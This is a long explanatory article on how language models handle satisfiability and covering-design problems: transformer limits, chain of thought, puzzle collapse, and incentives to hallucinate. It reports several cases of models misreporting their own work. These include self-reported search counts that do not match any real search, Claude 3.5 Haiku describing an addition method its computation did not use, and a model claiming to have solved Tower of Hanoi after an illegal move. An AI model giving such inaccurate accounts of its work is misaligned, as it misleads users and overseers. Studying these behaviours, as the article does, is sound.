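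Zhang and colleagues also translated the paired formulas into *vertex cover* problems, which ask for a limited number of points that include at least one end of every link in a network. The right answers stay the same, but GPT-5's score at 25 variables fell from 0.79 to about 0.27. The standard translation turns a formula of that size into a network of more than 300 points, so the extra length may explain part of the fall. Across all the models, 75.3% of answers were the same for both versions. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a sign of stable decision rules, and it may be, but a model that always answered "yes" would also give the same answer to both versions.

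The paired score can also make a result look worse than it is. On a set of map-colouring problems, GPT-5 had an accuracy of 77% and an ADR of 0.60. Two independent answers that are each right 77% of the time are both right about 59% of the time, so the ADR adds little information here beyond the accuracy. Zhang and colleagues, however, take the lower score as a sign that accuracy overstates reasoning ability.

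Most of these models are no longer current, and GPT-6 Astra's coverings of 30 points suggest that newer ones can keep track of far more conditions. The method should still work for them, and in principle for designs, if a solver can supply the right answers and a small change can reverse them. Eight people and nine people in four groups make such a pair. But a model may have learned the published covering numbers for both, so this pair would be more useful for exposing a habit than for ruling out recall.

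### Asking a model how much it searched

One could ask the model how it got its answer, and a solver's steps help show what a truthful reply would contain. A solver picks a variable and tries a value, which is called a *branch*. It then fills in every value that the clauses now force. If a clause can no longer be true, the solver has reached a *conflict*. It works out which earlier choices caused the conflict, records a new clause to avoid repeating them, and goes back to try something else. For formulas with 75 variables, MiniSat's typical number of branches peaks sharply near 4.26 clauses per variable.

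In their first experiment, Zhang and colleagues told each model to solve the formula step by step and report its branch and conflict counts. The reported branch counts did not follow this curve, but mostly stayed low or moved up and down with no clear pattern. Only Claude 3.5 Haiku's counts rose markedly, but its answers did not indicate which formulas were satisfiable, so even a rising count is weak evidence of a search.

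Zhang and colleagues conclude that the figures are largely a product of the text the model generates and do not measure an internal search. The experiment supports a slightly narrower claim, that the figures don't behave like a solver's. It compared them with MiniSat's count, not with the steps in each model's own working, so a model might have searched in some other way, or searched and lost count. The prompt also required a number and gave the model no way to say it hadn't kept one. The figures therefore differ from unprompted false claims of having run code, but they should make users wary of any statistic a model gives about its own effort.

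### Does success depend on luck?

Another approach is to vary how much luck can help. Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025), in *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, used 3-SAT formulas with at most ten variables, and so at most 1,024 possible assignments. In one version, the model saw the formula as lists of numbers. In another, it had to choose dishes for a group so that, for each person, the menu included at least one dish they liked or left out at least one they disliked. In the main test, the model had to give a solution if one existed.

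All the models did worse near the critical ratio. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 fell to about 10% there. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model built on V3, did better on these hard formulas than the other models did on the easy ones.

Formulas that do have solutions give a more revealing comparison. Some have many solutions and others have very few, so picking values at random succeeds more often on those with many. The other models were more accurate when there were more solutions, but R1's accuracy stayed about the same. This suggests that R1 didn't get its answers by lucky picking. A systematic search would produce the same steady accuracy, though other processes could too.

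R1's chain of thought was visible, so Hazra and colleagues could compare its steps with known search methods. R1 tried values, followed their consequences, and went back when it reached a contradiction. GPT-4o made its choices in one pass without revising them. R1 also wrote more for longer formulas, while the other models' answers stayed about the same length.

But R1 made mistakes that a solver doesn't make. It overlooked clauses, in one case considering only 47 of 48, and it sometimes treated a variable as fixed after undoing the choice that had fixed it. It also stopped early. On one satisfiable formula, R1 wrote that every path it tried seemed to end in a contradiction and concluded that the formula might be unsatisfiable, although it had left parts of the search unexplored. It then answered "unsatisfiable", which was a guess even though it had done a good deal of real searching first.

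Checking the written steps can therefore settle some cases that a score cannot. The steps prove the answer if they are all correct and cover every possibility, but a gap leaves it unsupported. Either way, the text doesn't prove that the model's internal computation followed the same steps.

The reply to another formula is visibly a guess. The model wrote that it could not run a solver, could not feasibly work through the problem by hand, and could not determine the output. It then returned an empty list, which the instructions had defined as the answer for an unsatisfiable formula. A scoring program that reads only the final line would record this as a claim that no solution exists, and would mark it correct if none did.

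R1's results also come from very small problems. Hazra and colleagues point out that ordinary solvers handle thousands of variables. The DeepSeek reasoning model that Zhang and colleagues tested did well on the smallest formulas but was right only about half the time on those with 25 or more variables. The two studies are consistent if these models can carry out a short search but lose track of a longer one.

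### What a sudden collapse shows

A third test is to make the problems gradually larger and see how the model fails. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to six models and nine kinds of puzzle, including satisfiability, Sudoku and the Tower of Hanoi. A program accepted only complete and valid solutions. In the satisfiability puzzles, the model had to supply values for the variables, so answering "satisfiable" was not enough.

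All six models passed the first two levels of satisfiability. Most failed from the third level on, but GPT-5 Pro kept finding valid assignments through the sixth. A valid assignment proves that the formula is satisfiable, so these answers are correct however GPT-5 Pro found them.

Utsho and colleagues hypothesized that a model following a real procedure would get worse gradually, while one relying on rules of thumb would fail abruptly. They found mostly abrupt failures and concluded that the models' reasoning is brittle. But the abruptness of these failures is weak evidence about their cause.

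A model's success rate can collapse as a puzzle grows, even if the model follows the same correct procedure throughout. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. A model that follows the correct procedure but makes a mistake once in every thousand moves on average would finish without a mistake 88% of the time with seven discs, 36% with ten, and less than 2% with twelve.

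Utsho and colleagues use the same kind of calculation to describe the puzzles, and they caution that their results do not mean the models "stop reasoning" on hard problems. They also found that longer working did not reliably lead to more correct answers. At the middle and higher levels, models often wrote more and still reached an invalid solution, so long working is not a sign that the answer is sound.

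## Why does a model not search through the possibilities as it writes?

A language model uses roughly the same amount of computation for each token, however hard the question. Nearly all current models are *transformers*, which turn the text so far into lists of numbers, one per token, and pass them through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, every position collects information from earlier positions (a step called *attention*) and then transforms its own list. The last layer produces the probabilities for the next token. One trip through the stack is called a *forward pass*. If a model immediately answers "four" or "five", it produces that word in a single pass.

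A longer question gives the model more positions to process in parallel, but no more layers. Any step that needs the result of an earlier step has to happen in a later layer, so one pass can fit only a limited number of dependent steps. To do more, the model has to write a token and use it as input to the next pass. The model therefore can't do a long step-by-step search if it answers immediately, and a search carried out in writing uses up tokens.

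### What the search would cost

For nine people in groups of five, there are 126 possible groups and 10,009,125 ways to choose four of them. A program can test them all within seconds. It stores each group as a row of 36 bits, one for each pair of people, and sets a bit to 1 if the group contains that pair. For each choice of four groups, it merges the rows, keeping a 1 wherever any row has one, and checks whether all 36 bits are 1. No choice passes, which proves that four groups cannot include every pair.

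A model that wrote out the same search would need about 20 tokens per combination, one for each place in the four groups, or 200 million tokens before any checking. At 100 tokens a second, writing the list would take 23 days. The list would be more than 1,500 times the 128,000 tokens that Zhang allowed for each construction problem.

Symmetry shortens the list. The nine people are interchangeable, so we can call the members of one group 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. That leaves three groups to choose from the other 125, which gives 317,750 combinations. Listing them still takes almost five million tokens. The counting proof for C(9,5,2) takes only a few hundred, because it deals with every family of four groups at once.

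A model can therefore reach a proven answer without searching if it finds an argument like this one. But there is no general method for finding one, and a short argument may not exist. For C(12,6,4), counting showed what a covering with 40 blocks would have to look like, but Krug still needed a solver to rule it out.

A single pass involves enough arithmetic to test every combination in the nine-person problem. Testing all ten million takes at most about 1.4 billion look-ups, and a model that uses 100 billion *parameters*, the numbers that training adjusts, does around 200 billion additions and multiplications for every token. The combinations don't depend on one another, so a single pass could in principle test them all side by side. But the parameters determine what the arithmetic computes, so training would have to turn part of the model into a search program for this one kind of question.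 Even such a program would be hopeless for the 12-point covering.

### What a chain of thought adds in theory

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved a limit on what a transformer can compute in one pass. They showed that threshold circuits whose depth stays constant as the input grows can simulate a transformer that answers at once. A *threshold circuit* is a network of simple gates, some of which check whether enough of their inputs are on. Its depth is the largest number of gates that a signal can pass through, one after another, before it reaches the output. The proof assumes that the number of digits in the model's arithmetic grows only logarithmically with the input length.

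The theorem matters because many problems seem to need more depth than that. A problem is solvable in *polynomial time* if the number of steps needed to solve it never exceeds some fixed power of the input length. Most computer scientists believe that some problems solvable in polynomial time need more than a logarithmic amount of memory, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, a transformer that answers immediately cannot reliably solve linear equations of every size.

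*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) then showed that the gain from writing before answering depends on how much the model writes.

| Tokens of working, for an input of length n | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | At most what constant-depth threshold circuits can solve |
| About log n | At most what a computer can solve with memory proportional to log n |
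| Proportional to n | At least whatever a machine with a fixed number of states can decide by reading the input once |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

The positive results come from using the written tokens as memory. A transformer with suitable parameters can imitate a *Turing machine*, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by writing one token per step. Conversely, a Turing machine can reproduce t tokens of working on an input of length n in roughly t² + n² steps. A chain of thought can therefore carry out a search, but a short chain cannot replace an enormous search.

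These positive results also assume an idealised transformer. Its attention must pick out some tokens and weigh them equally, no position may attend to itself, and a rescaling step in each layer must be slightly more flexible than usual. The upper limits hold without these three assumptions.

We can infer little from the theorems about how a particular trained model will answer a particular question. They concern inputs of growing length, so they don't rule out any single answer, and a transformer can store C(9,5,2) = 5 as easily as the name of a capital city. Theorems that a transformer can solve a problem prove only that suitable parameters exist, and training may never find them.

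The theorems also don't guarantee that a chain of reasonable length can solve design problems in general. Solvers translate these problems into satisfiability, for which nobody knows a polynomial-time method. Merrill and Sabharwal add that running a large transformer for even a polynomial number of passes would probably be impractical.

### Removing the chain of thought

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measures how far trained models get in a single pass. Its main task amounts to tracking an object with 60 possible orientations through a list of rotations and naming the final orientation. The order of the rotations matters, and a random guess is right 1.7% of the time.

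Small transformers that learned to write down the orientation after every rotation reached 100% accuracy on lists of up to 128 rotations. When He and colleagues replaced these written steps with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%. Models that learned to answer without writing any steps could follow about 8 rotations with two layers, 30 with four layers and 110 with eight.

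The experiments also show that training can fail to find a method that exists. In a variant of the task, a shallow circuit can compute the answer for lists of any length, but the models that didn't write out their working still got only a quarter of the answers right at 128 steps.

Larger models also needed to write out their working, but this was often not enough. When Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, could finish its chain of thought, it was right 62% of the time on lists of four rotations and 29% on lists of eight. With filler or no working, no Qwen3 model in the test exceeded 3%. On lists longer than eight, none exceeded 7.5% even with the full chain of thought.

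Following rotations tests dependent steps more purely than a design problem does. A program can test families of blocks in any order, but a solver's next choice depends on the conflicts it has already found. The single-pass limit therefore applies most directly to the solver's kind of systematic search.

He and colleagues also removed the working from ordinary mathematics problems. On MATH-500, a public set of competition problems, the scores of four open models fell by 52 to 60 percentage points, to between 13% and 33%. He and colleagues attribute the remaining correct answers to problems that a model can solve in one pass. Some of these answers may be recalled, because the problems and their solutions are public. Part of the drop may also come from the strange input, because models rarely have to answer after a block of filler. But scores with an empty chain and with the other replacements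 were within 11 points of each other.

In another test, He and colleagues kept only the beginning of the chain and made the model answer at once. They used problems from a 2024 American school competition. With half of its chain, Qwen3-32B was right 33% of the time, and that half already stated the answer in 38% of the problems. With three quarters, the figures were 60% and 68%. This suggests the model seldom had the answer before it wrote it down.

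A model that answers without working through the steps can fail at even simple deductions. *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3.2, without a reasoning mode, failed when it had to combine two linked facts, such as A to B and B to C. The reasoning model DeepSeek R1 kept its error rate below 1%, though the rate rose with longer chains. Training evidently matters as well, because without a reasoning mode Gemini 3 Flash did considerably better than DeepSeek-V3.2, with an error rate of at most about 22% on the largest problems.

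### What fills the gap

A model can still produce a number without searching or finding an argument. Arithmetic offers some evidence of how, because researchers can trace short calculations inside a model. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examines four models, including two versions of Meta's Llama 3, as they complete problems such as "226 − 68 =" in a single pass.

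Nikankin and colleagues looked at *neurons*, individual values inside a layer that are large for some inputs and small for others. One neuron responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180. Others respond when, say, the first number is even or falls in a certain range. Many such neurons each slightly raise the scores of some possible answers, and 158 ends up with the highest total. They call this a "bag of heuristics", or rules of thumb. The model uses neither the method taught in school nor a memorised list of every possible problem.

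To check that these rules produce the answers, Nikankin and colleagues switched off the neurons belonging to one rule at a time. Accuracy dropped from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and it dropped more on problems that matched the rule than on others. They also compared 50 correct answers with 50 wrong ones. On average, the problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons, but together these neurons supported the right answer slightly less. The model therefore uses the same rules in right and wrong answers, and a wrong answer doesn't mean that it lacked a rule for the problem.

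A rule of thumb can work well until a problem depends on something the rule ignores. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) found that models add numbers by looking only one digit ahead for a carry. In 147 + 255, the hundreds add up to 3 and the tens to 9, so a model looking one digit ahead cannot tell whether the answer starts with 3 or 4. The answer is 402, because 7 + 5 carries a 1 into the tens, which then carry a 1 into the hundreds. Baeumel and colleagues report that the rule works fairly well for two numbers but fails for several, because the carries are more complicated.

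Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, combines two methods to add 36 and 59. One part of the model estimates that the sum is near 92. Another part works out that the sum must end in 5 because the numbers end in 6 and 9. Together they give 95. When a user asked how it got the answer, the model replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The traced computation shows no sign of this schoolbook method, though the tracing captures only part of what the model computes. The explanation and the computation probably differ because the model learned to explain addition from written explanations and learned to add separately.

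None of these experiments involved designs, so applying them to covering numbers is an inference. But the nine-person problem offers several shortcuts that would each fit in a single pass:

- There are 36 pairs and each group covers 10, so division gives 3.6, which rounds up to four.
- The Schönheim formula also gives four.
- The answer for eight people, a very similar problem, is four.

All of these wrongly point to four groups, because none of them reflects the overlapping pairs that make four impossible. If a model combines hints about designs the way it combines hints about sums, it could give "four" a high probability. A recalled table entry would point to five but would not provide a proof.

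### The dispute over long puzzles

In June 2025, researchers disagreed publicly about whether reasoning models can carry out long procedures at all. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, tested models that are now well out of date, including o3-mini, DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It used four puzzles whose size could be increased step by step, including the Tower of Hanoi and a river-crossing puzzle in which actors and their agents have to share a small boat. A program checked every move.

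On each puzzle, accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size. In the Tower of Hanoi, the decline began at seven or eight discs. At first, the models wrote more as the puzzles grew, but near the size where accuracy collapsed they began to write less, even though they mostly had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm made little difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had fundamental limits in exact computation.

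Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the tests were largely to blame. The river-crossing puzzle has no solution when there are more than five actor-agent pairs and the boat holds three, so no model could have solved those cases. In the Tower of Hanoi, each extra disc doubles the number of moves, and at about ten tokens per move, the full list for 13 discs would exceed a limit of 64,000 tokens. One model had written that it was stopping to keep its answer from getting too long. When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 discs, nearly all the answers were correct.

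Lawsen's reply also had problems. He credited Claude Opus with most of the writing, and he corrected an earlier calculation of how many tokens the models needed. He acknowledged that he had run too few trials for firm statistics and that the collapse came well before the models reached their output limits.

In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 discs. But output limits can't explain the mistakes that models make early in a solution. The team pointed out that models already failed the river crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. In the Tower of Hanoi with eight discs, which takes 255 moves, models typically made their first illegal move around the 40th.

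Both sides were partly right. The models could state the right procedure, as Lawsen's programs show, although they may have recalled a famous algorithm rather than worked it out. But the early mistakes show that they could not reliably carry out the procedure in writing.

It is unclear why the models wrote less on the hardest puzzles. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) describes one interpretation, that the models implicitly recognised they could not finish, while Lawsen suggests that they misjudged how much room they had. Neither explanation follows from the token counts alone.

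A model does not necessarily stop when it makes a mistake. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes how Qwen3-4B, a small model, attempted the Tower of Hanoi with seven discs, which takes at least 127 moves. Its 23rd move was illegal, but the model kept listing moves and at move 63 wrote that all the discs had reached the last peg.

Later experiments suggest that the collapse could instead come from small random errors that accumulate. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) asked models for the first moves of a puzzle with ten discs and labelled the discs in random order, so that a memorised solution would not help. Accuracy collapsed again as the number of moves grew, and the decline fitted a formula for accumulating errors. The fit doesn't rule out other causes.

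If small errors are the problem, dividing the work and correcting mistakes along the way should help. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system called MAKER that split the 20-disc Tower of Hanoi into small steps and completed more than a million moves without an error. The whole system achieved this on a puzzle with a known procedure, so the result doesn't show that the same approach would find an unknown design.

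Newer models still make errors on long sequences of dependent steps. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested two frontier models, OpenAI's Sol and Anthropic's Opus, on unfamiliar problems of increasing depth. Without tools, each model got 3 out of 100 right at a depth of 127. At 255, Sol got one right and Opus got none. All of these requests ran to completion, so failed requests don't explain the low scores. When the models could write and run code, accuracy was 88%.

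## Why does training favour a confident number over "I don't know"?

A model that cannot work out a covering number could say so, but *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that training discourages this in two ways. Models first learn to imitate text, which makes some false statements statistically unavoidable. Developers then select and adjust the models using tests in which a guess can earn a point and "I don't know" almost never does. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, revised the argument and added experiments. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI.

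### From judging statements to producing them

In *pretraining*, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text. The result is a *base model*, which assigns a probability to every possible text. The first theorem connects a base model's ability to tell valid statements from errors with its ability to produce valid statements.

Kalai and colleagues imagine a test called "Is-It-Valid". Half of its statements come from the training text, which the proof assumes to be free of errors. The other half are errors picked at random from all the plausible ones. The base model acts as the judge, and it accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|. The theorem is

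err ≥ 2 × errᵢᵢᵥ − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that the model produces an error when it generates text.
- errᵢᵢᵥ is the share of the test's statements that the model misjudges.
- |V| and |E| are the numbers of plausible statements that are valid and erroneous.
- δ (delta) is a gap in calibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the statements it accepts and the share of the training text that those statements make up.

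The factor of two arises in both ways of misjudging a statement. When the model accepts an error, the test picks that error with probability 1/(2|E|), but the model produces it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as large. Now suppose the model rejects valid statements that make up 30% of the training text, and so 15% of the test. If δ is zero, the model also assigns 30% of its probability to statements below the cut-off. Valid statements account for at most |V|/|E| of that, because there are |V| of them and each one below the cut-off gets at most 1/|E|, so the rest goes to errors.

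A second version of the theorem, for questions and answers, replaces |V|/|E| with the largest number of valid answers to any question divided by the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. For example, suppose every answer to a birthday question in the training text is a date, and a model has no information about the people. It gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365, which is below the cut-off of 1/364, so it rejects every date. It therefore misjudges the true dates, which make up half of the test. There are two valid answers, the true date and "I don't know", so the theorem gives an error rate of at least 1 − 2/364, or 99.5%. The actual rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

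The theorem is much weaker for some design problems. If the plausible values of C(9,5,2) run from three to seven, there are four wrong answers and two valid ones, the correct value and "I don't know". A model guessing at random among the five values would be wrong 80% of the time, but the theorem guarantees only that the error rate is at least 50%. It guarantees nothing when the question is whether a design exists, because there is only one wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate result for questions with exactly one right answer and no option to abstain. With C options, the error rate is at least 2(1 − 1/C) times the misjudgement rate at the best possible cut-off, and this factor is 1 for a yes-or-no question.

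When the question asks for the groups themselves instead, almost every possible answer is wrong. Of the 244 million ways to choose five groups from nine people, only 3,780 cover every pair.

### Facts that occur only once

Some facts follow no pattern that a model could learn. Birthdays are an example, since knowing a thousand of them doesn't help to predict the next one. For such facts, Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

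err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples and m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The *singleton rate*, sr, is the number of questions answered exactly once in the data, divided by N. Suppose there are a billion training examples, and a fifth of them are birthdays that occur only once, so sr is 20%. The second and third terms together subtract about one percentage point, so a calibrated base model would be wrong at least 19% of the time.

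The reasoning goes back to a method developed by Alan Turing. The share of items that occur only once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. A model that has memorised the facts it has seen can still only guess at new ones.

A base model could also abstain, but it doesn't do so often enough because it copies the rate of abstention in its training text. In their proof, Kalai and colleagues describe a simple learning method that nearly reaches the lower limit on errors while staying perfectly calibrated. It memorises every answer in the data. When it meets a new question, it says "I don't know" only as often as the training text does for that question, even though it hasn't memorised an answer, and otherwise picks one at random. Articles about covering numbers mostly state numbers, so a base model that imitates them would mostly state numbers too.

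The theorem assumes that the right answers are random and independent of one another, which isn't fully true of covering numbers. The value of C(9,5,2) is determined by 9, 5 and 2, and formulas predict many such values correctly. But for a model that cannot do the calculation, a value that the formulas get wrong may be as hard to predict as a birthday. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem also doesn't easily explain invented references, because most published papers are mentioned more than once.

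### Questions that are hard to compute

The case closest to design problems appears in the preprint but not in the *Nature* article. Kalai and colleagues consider questions of the form "What is the decryption of this message?", where the model has no key. If the encryption is secure, no efficient program can reliably tell a correct decryption from a false one. By the first theorem, a base model will then give a false decryption with a probability of at least

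1 − β − 2/(|M| − 1) − δ

where |M| is the number of possible messages and β measures how far the model's judgement beats chance. A β of 0 means that it misjudges half of the test, and a β of 1 that it misjudges nothing. With a million possible messages, a β of 0.01 and perfect calibration, the model would be wrong about 99% of the time. "I don't know" is a valid answer here too, but the training text in the example always supplies a decryption, so a calibrated model does the same.

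A short program can check a list of blocks but not a decryption, so the theorem doesn't rule out a base model that produces only valid coverings. A claim that no smaller covering exists is more like the decryption, since it can be very hard to check, as it was for C(12,6,4).

Models also make mistakes on questions that are easy to compute. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered two or three each time. DeepSeek R1, which spelled the word out in its chain of thought, correctly answered one. Kalai and colleagues attribute such errors to a poor model of the task. A model that gives a covering number without any working could go wrong in the same way, because a single forward pass allows few steps that depend on earlier ones.

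### Why confident wording tells the reader so little

Grammar and phrasing recur throughout the training text, so a base model learns them well even if it hasn't learned a particular fact. Suppose a model gives "four" a probability of 45% and "five" 40%. If the software picks "four", the sentence around it can read the same as it would if the probability were 99%, and the user usually doesn't see the probability.

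A precise answer can therefore be a random guess. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 to give Adam Kalai's birthday in day-month format, but only if it knew the date. In three attempts it answered 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

A model's hidden probabilities can be more informative than its words. In pretraining, the penalty for each text is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If the total probability the model gave to statements above the cut-off was too low, scaling up all their probabilities would lower the average penalty. The gap δ is the slope of the penalty under this scaling, so successful pretraining should bring it close to zero. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the base model was well calibrated and that reinforcement learning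 made its calibration worse.

That reinforcement learning was part of *post-training*, the later stages in which developers teach a base model to follow instructions and give better answers. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, compared the stages of four openly published training recipes for small models. Overconfidence on multiple-choice questions, measured as the average probability of the chosen option minus the share of correct choices, rose by 9.3 percentage points from the stage that trains on example answers to the stage that trains on preferences between answers. But the information about uncertainty may survive in a distorted form. Moon cites earlier work in which models trained on human feedback looked badly calibrated until the researchers adjusted one setting, the temperature, which controls how evenly the probabilities are spread.

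Poor calibration in this sense isn't always bad. A model that says "I don't know" whenever it lacks an answer uses the phrase much more often than its training text does, so its δ is large. Kalai and colleagues conclude that a model that never makes errors cannot be calibrated to the text, and that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. They give a simple counterexample for other systems, one that answers from a question-and-answer database and a calculator and replies "I don't know" to everything else.

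### What a test score rewards

Post-training could teach a model to abstain, but most tests discourage it. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score is p if it answers and 0 if it abstains. Any guess with a positive chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

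A penalty for errors changes this. If the test deducts L points for an error, the expected score for answering is p − (1 − p)L, which is above zero when p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only when p is above a chosen threshold t, the tester sets L = t/(1 − t), which makes L/(1 + L) equal to t.

For t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 points. A model that is 40% sure that C(9,5,2) is 5 can expect 0.4 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4 points if it answers, and 0 if it abstains. At 75% confidence it would break even, since 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0. The table gives the expected score of the same 40% guess under other thresholds.

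| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.40 | Answer |
| 0.25 | 1/3 | 0.20 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.20 | Abstain |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.40 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −5.00 | Abstain |

The preprint mistakenly gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2. Its own formula gives 3, as does the *Nature* article. The article also describes an equivalent rule with no negative scores, in which a right answer earns 1, an error earns 0 and abstaining earns t. The 40% guess would then be worth 0.40 points and abstaining 0.75.

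Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses language models to score replies from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user may get 3 or 4, while a fair answer with some hallucinations gets 5 or 6. Pati and colleagues also gave no credit for "I don't know" on their design problems.

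Two OpenAI models illustrate the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, was right on 20.6% and wrong on 76.8%. GPT-5-mini was right on 16.0%, wrong on 20.8%, and declined to answer the rest. o4-mini scores higher on accuracy, although it made almost four times as many errors. If a correct answer earned 1 point, an error lost 1 point and declining scored 0, o4-mini would average −0.56 points per question and GPT-5-mini −0.05. When both models were instructed to answer every question, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate.

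This comparison shows that accuracy scores favour guessing, but it doesn't show that they caused o4-mini to guess. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers effectively optimise for these scores when they choose data, model designs and training methods. That is plausible, but OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it scored lower, so developers evidently don't consider accuracy alone. Right-or-wrong grading encourages guessing more directly if developers also use it as the reward in reinforcement learning. A lucky "five" would then earn the same reward as a "five" with a complete proof, and training would make both kinds of answer more likely.

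### Does stating the penalty change the answers?

Kalai and colleagues propose changing established benchmarks rather than adding another hallucination test. Each question would state its scoring rule, which they call an *open rubric*, so a model could guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high.

Kalai and colleagues tested the idea in February 2026 by giving SimpleQA to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The table gives average scores with a penalty of 1 per error. In the first column, the models were not told about the penalty, and in the second, the question stated the rule. For the third column, each model also answered the question twice and judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did not, the system replied "I don't know".

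| Model | Penalty not stated | Penalty stated | Stated, with agreement check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the rule and using the agreement check each helped every model. But under ordinary grading, the check lowered accuracy for all four models, from 49% to 36% for Grok 4. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have a reason to leave the check out.

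With penalties of 3 and 9, however, all four models scored below zero without the check, even though the question stated the penalty. They would have done better by never answering. They generally abstained more as the threshold rose, but not nearly enough.

Moon tested the proposal on twelve versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a one-line instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points, so the models were responding to the wording rather than the threshold.

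Small models barely used a confidence threshold even when they were told the odds, so not knowing how likely they are to be right doesn't seem to fully explain the failure. Moon showed them a candidate answer, told them the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it. Under the rule, a model should give an answer with an 80% chance of being correct at a threshold of 0.5 and withhold it at 0.9. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the models averaged 0.037.

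Moon's results may not apply to larger models, since the four in the *Nature* experiment did respond to the threshold. But Moon's results do show that frequent abstention is poor evidence that a model is weighing its chances. Large models can also be too cautious. In a study that Moon summarises, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of only 10%.

These experiments changed the instructions, not the training. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) appears, from its title and training prompts, to build the penalty into training, with +1 for a right answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for "I don't know". According to Moon, attempts to train models this way have had mixed results. A single model told the penalty responded to it only weakly, while models that were each trained for one fixed penalty did well when that penalty was high. In another experiment, reinforcement learning produced a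 model that always abstained. Anthropic has started to report a "net score" that subtracts a point for each error, but this doesn't establish that reporting the score reduces errors.

### Problems that nobody can answer

OpenAI's post about the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, argues that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer however large the model is or however well it searches. This answers the objection that the grading needn't change because better models will eventually be always right and so never hallucinate. The post also argues that hallucinations aren't inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

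Open covering numbers are good examples of such questions. When the best known bounds are 40 and 41, the right reply is that the value is one or the other and nobody knows which. This is more useful than "I don't know", but a test that accepts only a single number cannot reward it. Kalai and colleagues accept that dividing replies into right, wrong and abstaining is a simplification, and that models have other ways to express doubt.

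Some impossible problems are easy to recognise. In an example from *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), a boy wants to divide 10 by 0 and asks what number to multiply 10 by instead. Llama 3.1 8B correctly replied that the reciprocal of 0 is undefined, and measurements of its internal values also indicated that the problem was unsolvable. But "undefined" is the standard textbook answer, so the example is weak evidence that a model would recognise an open problem in combinatorics.

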